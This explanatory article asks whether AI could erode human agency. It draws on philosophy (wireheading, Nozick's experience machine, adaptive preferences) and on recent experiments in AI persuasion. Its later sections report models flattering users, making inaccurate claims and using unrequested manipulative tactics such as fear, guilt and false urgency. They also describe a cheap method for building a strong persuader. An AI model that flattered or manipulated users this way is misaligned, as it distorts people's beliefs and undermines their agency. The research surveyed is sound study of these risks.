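# Could AI cause a mass loss of human agency, and how would it be measured?

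## What does it mean for people to lose their agency?

A mass loss of human agency is a hypothetical outcome of advanced AI in which people survive but can no longer change where society is going. Either they have stopped forming aims of their own, or their aims have no effect on what happens. They may still have food, company and entertainment, and may say in surveys that they are happy.

Writers on AI risk distinguish a loss of agency from extinction and from a takeover in which machines rule by force. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, a Mercatus Center essay from around 2023, calls it "human domestication" and compares it to the way people turned wolves into loyal companions. The essay rates domestication as far more likely than extinction, because an AI trying to survive would need people to pay its server bills and repair its cables. That reasoning is shaky, since robots could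 one day do the repairs. But the worry doesn't depend on it, because people could come to rely on systems that have no drive to survive.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, ask whether people can still get the things they care about, from a reliable food supply to friendships, whereas most discussion of AI and "loss of control" concerns control over the machines. They argue that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI gains it, and that software far below superintelligence can cause such disruption.

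Experts take the risk seriously, but the best-known estimates are weak evidence of how likely it is. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks, including "loss of human agency and autonomy", in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel gave every risk more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even with pragmatic countermeasures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. A loss of agency that left people comfortable would count mainly as intangible harm, which is the hardest of these to judge.

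### Having aims and being able to act on them

Agency is the ability to form one's own aims and to make outcomes depend on them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) gives the usual scholarly definition as "the capacity to act intentionally". That is too weak here, because a pensioner who wires her savings to a fraudster also acts intentionally, even though the aim behind her action came from the fraudster.

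The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, makes the same distinction in different words. It uses "autonomy" for the whole capacity and divides it into authenticity (having values and motives that are really one's own) and "agency" in a narrower sense (the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices). Chin and colleagues define control more briefly as the ability to "set and get goals". Their full definition adds that the goals must be attainable and must not be a foregone conclusion. The second condition excludes someone who wants only what is going to happen anyway, and so gets everything she wants without influencing what happens. Philosophers call a want that has shrunk to fit the remaining options an adaptive preference. The standard example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

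The two halves can fail separately, and each failure has its own image in the debate.

A declawed person still has aims but has lost the means to act on them or defend them. The term is informal, has no settled source, and compares the person to a cat without claws. For example, a tenant may want to fight an eviction when software handles every stage of the case and no official can reopen it. He knows what he wants, but he has no labor to withhold and no vote that matters to the people who run the system, so nothing he does changes the result.

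A wireheaded person has the opposite problem. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, explains wireheading by imagining a counter in an agent's head that registers how satisfied it is. If something reaches in and turns the counter up, the agent becomes very satisfied although it has achieved none of its goals. The term comes from experiments in which rats could stimulate their own pleasure centers through implanted electrodes, and some pressed the button until they died of hunger or thirst. In AI safety the word often refers to a machine that tampers with its own reward. It came to cover people through thought experiments about a powerful AI that has the instruction to make humans happy and carries it out by drugging them. Applied to people, wireheading means satisfying or replacing their wants directly, so that they stop pursuing what they used to care about. No electrode is necessary.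 A wireheaded person may keep her money, her legal rights and her free evenings, and never again use them for the things that once mattered to her. (Whether she has lost anything if she is content is a philosophical dispute of its own.)

The difference affects how the loss can be detected. A survey that asks people whether they can get what they want should find the declawed, who complain, at least at first, but the wireheaded would answer it cheerfully. Each condition can also lead to the other. Someone who can never act on an aim may in time drop it, and someone who has stopped caring about politics is unlikely to notice when her vote stops counting.

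Bales (2024), as summarized by Chin and colleagues, describes three mechanisms of AI takeover. All three concern power, and none covers the case of a person who keeps her power but loses her aims. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Incapacitation, which is close to declawing, undermines people's power to acquire desirable things. In disenfranchisement, AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future.

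### Handing things over without losing agency

People hand over tasks and decisions all the time, and if every case counted as a loss of agency the idea would be useless.

People can delegate work without losing their agency if they can still redirect it. A shopkeeper who gives the books to an accountant still decides what the business is for, and can look at the results or find another accountant. Chin and colleagues make the same point with a shepherd, who commands no individual sheep but controls the flock through the dog. This kind of control requires more than a right of final approval. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a study of how people work with chatbots, argues that having the final choice over whether to use an AI's output doesn't by itself establish control over what the AI then does. The study looks instead at whether users can revise an earlier direction and keep authority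 over how the system carries it out. A manager who approves forty plans a day without being able to follow any of them has the final choice but little control over the work.

Deference goes further, because the person hands over judgment as well as work. A patient who takes the pill her doctor recommends, without understanding how it works, is using the doctor's knowledge for her own ends. But if she lets the doctor decide whether another year of life is worth the misery of the treatment, she hands over a decision that depends on her own values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, makes roughly this distinction. It counts deference as disempowering when it leaves a person with distorted beliefs, with value judgments that aren't their own, or with actions that go against their values.

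A change in behavior is even weaker evidence that people have lost agency. Sharma and colleagues point out that designers usually intend a technology to change what people do. A commuter who buys an electric bike stops taking the bus, for example, and nobody thinks he has lost agency as a result.

Deskilling, the loss of an ability through disuse after a tool takes over the task, is harder to classify. A driver who follows a navigation app for ten years may no longer be able to find her way across town unaided. Sharma and colleagues see no loss of empowerment in a similar change, the replacement of celestial navigation by GPS. Chin and colleagues regard delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the displaced skill matters only in limited contexts, such as lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together, which matches made obsolete. The driver's reliance on the app meets that standard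 as long as her phone works. Losing the ability to weigh evidence, or to work out what she wants, would not meet it, because she would need those skills to notice that the tool had gone wrong.

A single bad outcome is also different from a lost ability. Sharma and colleagues describe someone who cares about a forest, has no time, and asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates his position and he sends it, they count him as disempowered in that situation, although he could still have written the comment himself. A loss of agency in the full sense would have to last. Single episodes are evidence of it only if they accumulate or weaken the ability to do otherwise.

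### One person's loss and a society's loss

Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to somebody and to some level of goals. They look separately at individuals, organized groups such as companies and governments, and humanity as a whole. A loss at one level doesn't necessarily carry over to another. For example, if a driver loses control of a truck, the delivery company can send a replacement.

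Conversely, every person may choose freely while nobody can change where society is going. This can happen without AI, as it has with urban freeways. The Mercatus Center essay notes that even the most damaging ones are hard to remove because too many people now depend on them. Each driver freely chooses whether to take the freeway, but no driver, and hardly any city council, can decide whether there will be one. The essay predicts that AI will become just as hard to remove because it will be decentralized and useful and have powerful defenders.

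A group can also lose agency to another group, as when a government uses AI to restrict what its citizens can say or do. But several groups can lose control at once without another gaining it, and Chin and colleagues point to market concentration as one reason. In 2025 three companies accounted for 88% of business use of language models through programming interfaces. A fault in one widely used model affects all its users at once, whereas people who decide separately make different mistakes. The broadest collective worry is gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces them, without any takeover.

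Evidence is much scarcer for effects at larger scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that damage to individual autonomy could accumulate across economic and political systems until it crosses some threshold, but calls this "highly speculative" and adds that methods for measuring such aggregate effects are lacking. Researchers also have not agreed on what autonomy means when people deal with AI, which makes even the individual effects hard to compare across studies.

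### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and nudging

Everyone's aims come partly from other people, so whether influence counts as a loss of agency depends on how it works. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject. Coercion uses force or threats. A robbery victim may reason perfectly well and still hand over the wallet. Manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) gives the example of Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya into doing something and is unwilling to use force. He might nag her, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his advice. The last tactic is the most important to watch for in AI advisers, because it affects the next decision as well as the present one.

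A nudge is a deliberate, subtle and non-coercive change in how a choice is presented, meant to get people to choose better. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree to it when they hear the survival rate. A cafeteria manager can put the healthier food at eye level. Defenders say that some framing is unavoidable, because something has to be at eye level. The encyclopedia replies that the prevalence of accidental influence doesn't excuse deliberate influence. Passengers on a packed subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a passenger who deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the closing doors. Philosophers still disagree about which nudges are manipulative.

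They have no agreed definition of manipulation either. If manipulation had to bypass reasoning completely, as subliminal advertising supposedly does, almost nothing would qualify, and none of Irving's tactics would. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's influential alternative defines it as hidden influence, but nagging and guilt trips are not hidden. Other accounts treat it as trickery or as pressure. The choice of definition affects what researchers will find. For example, a chatbot that tells a user it is trying to change her mind and then plays on her fear of being alone manipulates her under some of these definitions but not others. A chatbot that states only facts might still manipulate users by selecting which ones to mention.

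Defining manipulation by how it works makes the term easier to apply to AI, because nobody has to settle whether a chatbot intends anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influence in pursuit of a goal without the person's full awareness or understanding, but the report also covers unintended effects, such as the dependence that can develop when developers optimize a product for engagement.

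### Approval and sycophancy

One source of unintended influence is the way developers train chatbots. They start with a language model that has learned from a very large body of text, then adjust its behavior, partly with human feedback. In a common method, which Sharma and colleagues outline, developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions to reward the chatbot. Developers now also use other material, including synthetic examples based on written principles, but human feedback is still central. People often like agreement, so rewarding approval can also reward sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did,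 even when the users described deceptive or illegal behavior. This comparison can't show that training on approval caused the gap. But participants preferred the sycophantic models even when the advice was bad, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, so training on those preferences would reward flattery.

### Four routes to a loss of agency

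AI could reduce people's agency in four main ways. Persuasion and manipulation can change a person's aims, or the beliefs she uses to pursue them. Reliance, the share of her choices that follow an AI system's advice, can grow until she has neither the skill nor the habit of choosing without it. Substitute pleasures, such as artificial companions and endless made-to-order entertainment, can replace what she used to pursue. Cultural change can affect whole populations. If AI systems come to produce most of the stories and arguments people draw their aims from, those aims could shift without anyone trying to persuade them.

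## Would people who are content have lost anything?

The fear that pleasure could crowd out everything else people care about goes back to a discovery about rats. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, was sending electric pulses into the brain of a rat that was free to wander around an open enclosure. He noticed that the rat kept going back to where it had received the last pulse, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) then described rats that could deliver the pulses themselves. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the rats pressed a lever continually for nothing but a pulse, at rates comparable to those for natural rewards, so Olds and Milner inferred that the stimulation was rewarding in itself.

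In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reported that rats pressed a pedal up to 7,000 times an hour when it stimulated their brains through an electrode in the most effective place. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in their first hour, by accident. Well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet to reach the stimulation pedal, and they tolerated stronger shocks than rats that had gone a day without food would accept for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then continued at the same rate. But the effect depended heavily on the electrode's position. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down considerably when they had access all day, as if they had had enough, so the popular story of rats pressing until they die fits only the extreme cases.

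There are very few human cases. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes one, a 48-year-old woman who had certainly lost agency but was not content. Doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve severe pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. At worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family, and she developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. Several times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back. In the last two years the report covers, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and was almost completely inactive. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) quotes the case report at length.

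### Wanting without liking

Her case is less strange if wanting and liking are separate processes in the brain. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that they are. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so researchers can measure liking without relying on what the animal chooses. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never ate of their own accord, but they still licked their lips when sugar solution was put in their mouths. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food harder but showed no more signs of enjoying it. In another study, cocaine users repeatedly pressed a button for a dose too weak to feel, while insisting that the dose was worthless and that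 they were pressing both available buttons equally.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, even made rats seek out pain. They used light to activate certain neurons in the amygdala whenever a rat came within two centimeters of an electrified rod. Ordinary rats soon learned to avoid the rod, and averaged fewer than two shocks a day. The stimulated rats averaged about 14, and climbed over a barrier to get more. When the researchers switched off the light, the attraction mostly vanished. Roughly 40% of the stimulated rats wouldn't work for the light alone, yet they sought out the rod nearly as often as the others, which suggests that the rats weren't just accepting the shocks to get a pleasant stimulation.

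Robinson and Berridge are defending their own theory of addiction, and rival theories put more weight on escaping withdrawal. Whichever theory is right, an animal or a person can pursue something compulsively without enjoying it, so the hours people spend on a product are poor evidence that it makes them happy. Wireheading can therefore produce miserable people. Hardly anyone would deny that they have lost something, so the dispute is about people who really do enjoy the substitute.

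### The experience machine

Philosophers usually approach that dispute through a thought experiment that Robert Nozick introduced in 1974 and revised in 1989. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reproduces the later version. In it, a machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great poem or being loved. You choose the program, enter for the rest of your life, and forget that you did so. Friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy offer the machines to everyone, so you needn't stay out to look after other people.

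Nozick's target is the view that only how life feels from the inside makes it good or bad for the person living it. The best-known form is hedonism, on which the only things that count are pleasure and pain. The argument runs as follows:

1. If only experiences count, a life that feels better is a better life for the person who lives it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than an ordinary life.
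3. So, if only experiences count, people considering just their own good should enter.
4. Most people would refuse, even after setting aside duties to others and the risk of a breakdown.
5. The best explanation of their refusal is that contact with reality is itself part of a good life.
6. So experiences are not all that counts.

Most people do refuse the machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites surveys in which 84% and 71% of participants did so. Step 5 is the weak point, because people can value something that isn't valuable in itself, as many value money, and because they may refuse for other reasons.

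Hedonists have offered several reasons why people might refuse to plug into the experience machine even if it would be good for them. In one survey, about a third of the people who refused had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Others said they had responsibilities to their families, which is a good reason to refuse but doesn't bear on whether the machine would be good for them. Some may have dreaded the moment of plugging in and refused to avoid that displeasure.

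The most influential reply is that people prefer what they already have. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) cites an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% took the chance to swap. To test this explanation, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine that they were already in a machine, and asked whether they would leave. Nearly all said they would stay if their real life was in a maximum-security prison, but they split evenly if it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

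De Brigard's results considerably weaken the argument, though less than some hedonists suppose. The prison version shows little, because even people who value reality have good reason to stay in the machine if the alternative is prison. The even split over Monaco is stronger evidence, since a strong attachment to reality should have led more people to choose a real life of luxury. But leaving also meant losing every relationship they remembered, and half the students still chose to leave. The samples were also small. Weijers later asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine, a setup that should weaken any attachment to the status quo. A small majority (55%) chose the machine, but a large minority still preferred reality for her.

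Other philosophers compare two finished lives instead of posing a choice. Shelly Kagan imagines a businessman whose family loves him and whose colleagues respect him, and a second businessman who has exactly the same experiences although everyone around him is deceiving him for personal gain. Most people feel that the second life is worse. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answer that a moral judgment is influencing this feeling, because only the real life contributes something to the world. A survey probably couldn't settle whether they are right.

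However, we can judge whether someone has lost agency without deciding what makes a life good. A person in the machine no longer makes any difference to the world outside it, whatever she believes she is doing. A hedonist can consistently accept that this person has lost her agency but is no worse off for it, as long as she enjoys herself.

### In defense of safe wireheading

Some people would welcome direct brain stimulation if it were safe. Turchin and Denkenberger, who see it as a danger, report the writer J. Taylor's argument for it. Taylor quotes the Dalai Lama, who said he would be the first patient for an electrode that removed negative emotions without impairing intelligence or critical thought. She also cites experiments in which depressed people stimulated their own brains only while they were depressed, and she expects cheap, safe stimulation to make people more compassionate and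 motivated.

If Taylor is right about the effects, the usual objection fails. Someone who wakes up cheerful every morning and goes out to run a school has lost no aims, and she may pursue them better than when she was miserable. Suffering also reduces agency, since people can be too depressed even to answer a letter. The objection does apply when stimulation replaces what people used to do. Turchin and Denkenberger fear this because wireheading has no natural stopping point, and users might give up work and even stop looking after their health. They concede that societies have coped with addictions so far, because these either spread slowly or affected only a small part of the population. They also think it very unlikely that such technology alone would directly cause human extinction.

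### Shrunken wants and kindly masters

Contentment can also come from adaptive preferences, as when the fox who can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. Jon Elster made these preferences a subject of philosophy in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He distinguished them, which form without the person being aware of it, from character planning, in which a person deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics did. Elster suggested that freedom to do otherwise is evidence that a want is genuine. If someone could easily have the grapes and still doesn't want them, being unable to get them can't be the reason.

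The economist Amartya Sen argued that people's own reports can be a poor measure of their welfare. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of widowers but under 3% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, and Sen concluded that they had learned to expect very little. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and hadn't thought of their situation as something to complain about until a government program encouraged them to compare it with others'. She argues for judging a society by what people are able to do and be, whatever they say they want.

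Nussbaum's approach risks letting outsiders dismiss any preference they find odd. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and Elizabeth Barnes has argued that philosophers should not explain these reports away as adaptation. A preference that has changed under constraint deserves a closer look, but the constraint alone doesn't prove that the preference is defective.

Philip Pettit adds a concern about power. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power to interfere in a person's choices. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never give an unwelcome order, but he could at any moment, so the slave lives as he likes only because the master allows it. Pettit later connected this to adaptive preferences, arguing that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to love his cell or by charming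 the guard into leaving the door open. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that only the likelihood of interference matters, and that a power nobody will ever use doesn't reduce anyone's freedom. Their reply is strongest when the master's goodwill is certain, but it rarely is over a lifetime, and companies change owners more often than once a lifetime.

### Four tests for a change of wants

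These arguments suggest four questions to ask when somebody's wants have changed.

1. *Prior agreement.* Would the earlier self have agreed to the change?
2. *Informed endorsement.* Does the present self approve of it, knowing how it came about?
3. *Exit.* Can the person leave?
4. *Outside control.* Does someone else control the terms?

Asking about prior agreement takes account of the aims that are at risk. Asking about informed endorsement helps detect changes that happened without the person's knowledge. The question about exit comes from Elster's point about freedom to do otherwise, and it also helps identify compulsion. The last question is Pettit's. The table applies these questions to four people who might all say they are content.

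| | Prior agreement | Informed endorsement | Exit | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monk | Yes | Usually | Yes, at a cost | Partly: the abbot, under a rule |
| A patient on antidepressants | Usually | Usually | Yes, though stopping can be unpleasant | Very little |
| A contented subject in *Brave New World* | No earlier self to ask | Probably | No | Yes: the state |
| A person absorbed in an AI-made world | To the first evening, perhaps not to the rest | Depends on the person | In principle | Yes, if a company runs it |

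The monk gives up more than any of the others, including his property and most of his choices about how to spend the day. But the Rule of Saint Benedict requires a novice to hear the whole rule read three times over a year before he commits, and requires the monastery to keep his old clothes in case he leaves. The abbot must follow the rule too. Leaving after forty years, with no savings and no trade, would still be hard.

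The patient changes her feelings directly, as a wirehead does, yet few people worry about her. One reason is that she stays in touch with the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study in which 29% of people accepted the experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that made them feel wonderful without altering what they perceived. A better reason is that the treatment, when it works, helps her do things she cared about before she fell ill.

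In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state grows its citizens in bottles, teaches them slogans in their sleep and gives them a pleasure drug called soma. It does little to hide this. A contented citizen who toured the hatchery would probably approve of it, because her conditioning also shaped the standards she judges by. So asking people whether they approve of a process, even when they know how it works, can't show whether they have lost anything if the process shaped their standards too.

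The person in the AI-made world is the hardest to classify. Suppose he spends most of his waking hours among characters and adventures that a model generates for him. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) describes virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfillment. There is no reason to assume that this man is deluded. Whether real AI companions absorb people this much would have to be tested in trials. He can log off whenever he likes, but if his friends have drifted away and his job has gone, he has less to return to each year. The provider can also change the prices or rewrite his companions suddenly.

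### Where the tests conflict

Earlier and later selves can disagree, and neither is always right. A severely depressed man may refuse treatment because he is sure that nothing will help, then be grateful six months later that his sister talked him into it. An ambitious student might be appalled to learn that she will spend her thirties in a virtual world, then be happy once she is there. Research on status quo bias is a reason to give both judgments less weight, since people outside an experience machine tend to want to stay out, while people already inside are more inclined to stay. It also matters whether each person can still choose differently. The recovered man can take up his old aims or drop them, and he can stop the treatment and reconsider. The student's approval counts for less if she has lost the ability to live any other way.

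The freedom to exit can also conflict with a person's own commitments. Portenoy's patient asked her family to keep the stimulator from her because she wanted help keeping her resolution. A strict rule that people must always be able to do what they want at the moment would have required the family to give it back. They did give it back, and her life got worse. Restrictions that people choose with a clear head can protect their agency, as long as whoever enforces them answers to the person and not to a business that profits from keeping her from leaving.

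Outside control is a problem even with Nozick's experience machine. Nozick made the providers friendly and trustworthy so that readers would stop worrying about them. But on Pettit's account their friendliness makes no difference, because someone who has entered for life and forgotten doing so is completely in their power. In the 1974 version, users came out every two years to choose their next program, so they had a chance to leave and kept some control. A man who runs the whole fantasy on his own computer is under no one else's control, but he may still be unable to stop.

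Exit and outside control have a practical advantage as tests because someone else can check them, by looking at what happens to people who try to quit and at who can change the rules. Prior agreement and informed endorsement depend on asking the person, whose answer may be a product of the change being assessed.

The same difficulty affects any survey of happiness or life satisfaction. The monk and Huxley's citizen could give the same answer, and the widows near Calcutta reported better health than men who were probably better off. For a hedonist, a truthful report of happiness might settle whether a life is going well, but it wouldn't settle whether the person has kept her agency, because people can be satisfied when they are getting what they chose or when they have stopped choosing. Any measure of lost agency therefore also has to cover what people could still do if they wanted something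 else.

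## How far can AI systems change what people believe and do?

Of the four routes to a loss of agency, persuasion has the most experimental evidence, because it is easy to test. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a chatbot argue with them for about ten minutes, and ask again. A control group has no conversation or chats about something harmless. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points.

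### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 707 political issues and 17 models. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and which of eight strategies to use. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

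Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adding about 1.6 points. The later stages of training, called post-training, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, but it added only about 0.6 points to commercial models. A group without much money could therefore build a strong persuader from an open model, and the safeguards on commercial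 models wouldn't stop it.

Personalization had little effect. Telling the model a participant's opinions, or their age, gender and politics, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results don't establish what a chatbot could do with years of someone's private conversations, which contain much more than a few demographic facts.

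Models were most persuasive when researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Those models moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some subtler techniques did worse than that simple instruction, including moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

Greater persuasiveness came with somewhat lower accuracy. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This version was also more persuasive than the older GPT-4o, and its accuracy was about 12.5 percentage points lower.

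The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since they did not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people's views by about 16 points, or 26.5 among those who started out opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

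### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. In 18,978 conversations, 6,923 participants talked to either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. Most of the conversations were about one of ten UK policies. The AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

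| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | No preparation; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Three weeks' notice, 8 paid hours of research, choice of issues; same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
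| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Even the best human debater was less persuasive than the AI, with an estimated effect of 9.9 points compared with 13.9. Coaching didn't close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their effect rose by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

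When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Without those limits, the AI had produced 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. Its advantage was that it could say far more in the same time, and there is no sign here that it argues better than a champion debater sentence for sentence. Nobody who deploys a chatbot to win votes will impose these limits, so the AI would keep its advantage in practice.

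The researchers also tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. They hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and let participants give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants gave real money, but at most £1 each, and the canvassers had to persuade them by typing, which may not be what canvassers do best.

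### Does the number of claims explain it?

In both sets of experiments, listeners' views shifted more when the persuader made more checkable claims in a conversation, a measure Hackenburg and colleagues call claim density. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 groups of humans and AI systems. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

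This is mostly a correlation, however, and other research suggests that the number of claims isn't all that matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot argue against it. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but the drop was only 3.8 points when they instructed the chatbot to persuade without evidence or reasoning. Telling it to be brief halved its word count and cut its claims from about 26 to 18, yet belief fell by 13.8 points, so brevity did not detectably weaken the effect.

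The experiment could detect only large differences, so it doesn't refute the claim-density explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest that choosing the right counterevidence may matter more than presenting a lot of it. Their chatbot answered each person's own reasons for believing the theory, and a few good answers may have been enough. A chatbot arguing for a policy has to find a persuasive argument by trial and error, and may need more attempts.

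### Telling a model to manipulate

In the experiments so far, the AI mostly relied on facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when it is given other instructions. The researchers ran nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to oppose a policy, move imaginary savings into a riskier fund, or prefer one of two invented health supplements. With explicit steering, they also told the model to use manipulative tactics. With non-explicit steering, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive. A third group read information cards that were also one-sided. The table gives the share of participants who responded in each way.

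| | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Switched sides, of those who began opposed** | | | |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| **Committed bonus money** | | | |
| Public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both chatbots were much more effective than the cards in finance and moderately more effective in policy. In health, the chatbot given only a goal did no better than the cards at making people switch, and it was worse at strengthening their existing preferences. Participants found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful. The health cards also worked unusually well, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two countries, so a model that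 seems harmless in one test could still be effective elsewhere.

Behavior changed less than belief. On policy, more people signed a petition with the chatbots than with the cards (about 40% against 34%), but the difference in donations could be due to chance. Finance was the only area where the chatbots reliably changed what participants did with money. Participants there were betting on whichever investment plan they had ended up with, so the result partly measures confidence in the plan rather than obedience to the chatbot.

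Akbulut and colleagues also used another model to check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, yet both kinds of steering changed participants' beliefs at about the same rate. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while vilifying a group or casting doubt on the participant's other sources of information was associated with more. None of the tactics predicted behavior.

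These are only correlations. For example, a model might use guilt because the person is already resisting. The judge was also unreliable on borderline cases, agreeing with human raters only 57% of the time. Still, the number of manipulative tactics is a poor guide to a chatbot's influence. Counting them is useful because a tactic that bypasses someone's reasoning is objectionable even when it fails.

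The 8.8% is notable because nobody had asked for those tactics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found in an experiment with voice conversations that people's opinions can shift even when nobody has asked the model to persuade them.

### How long the changes last

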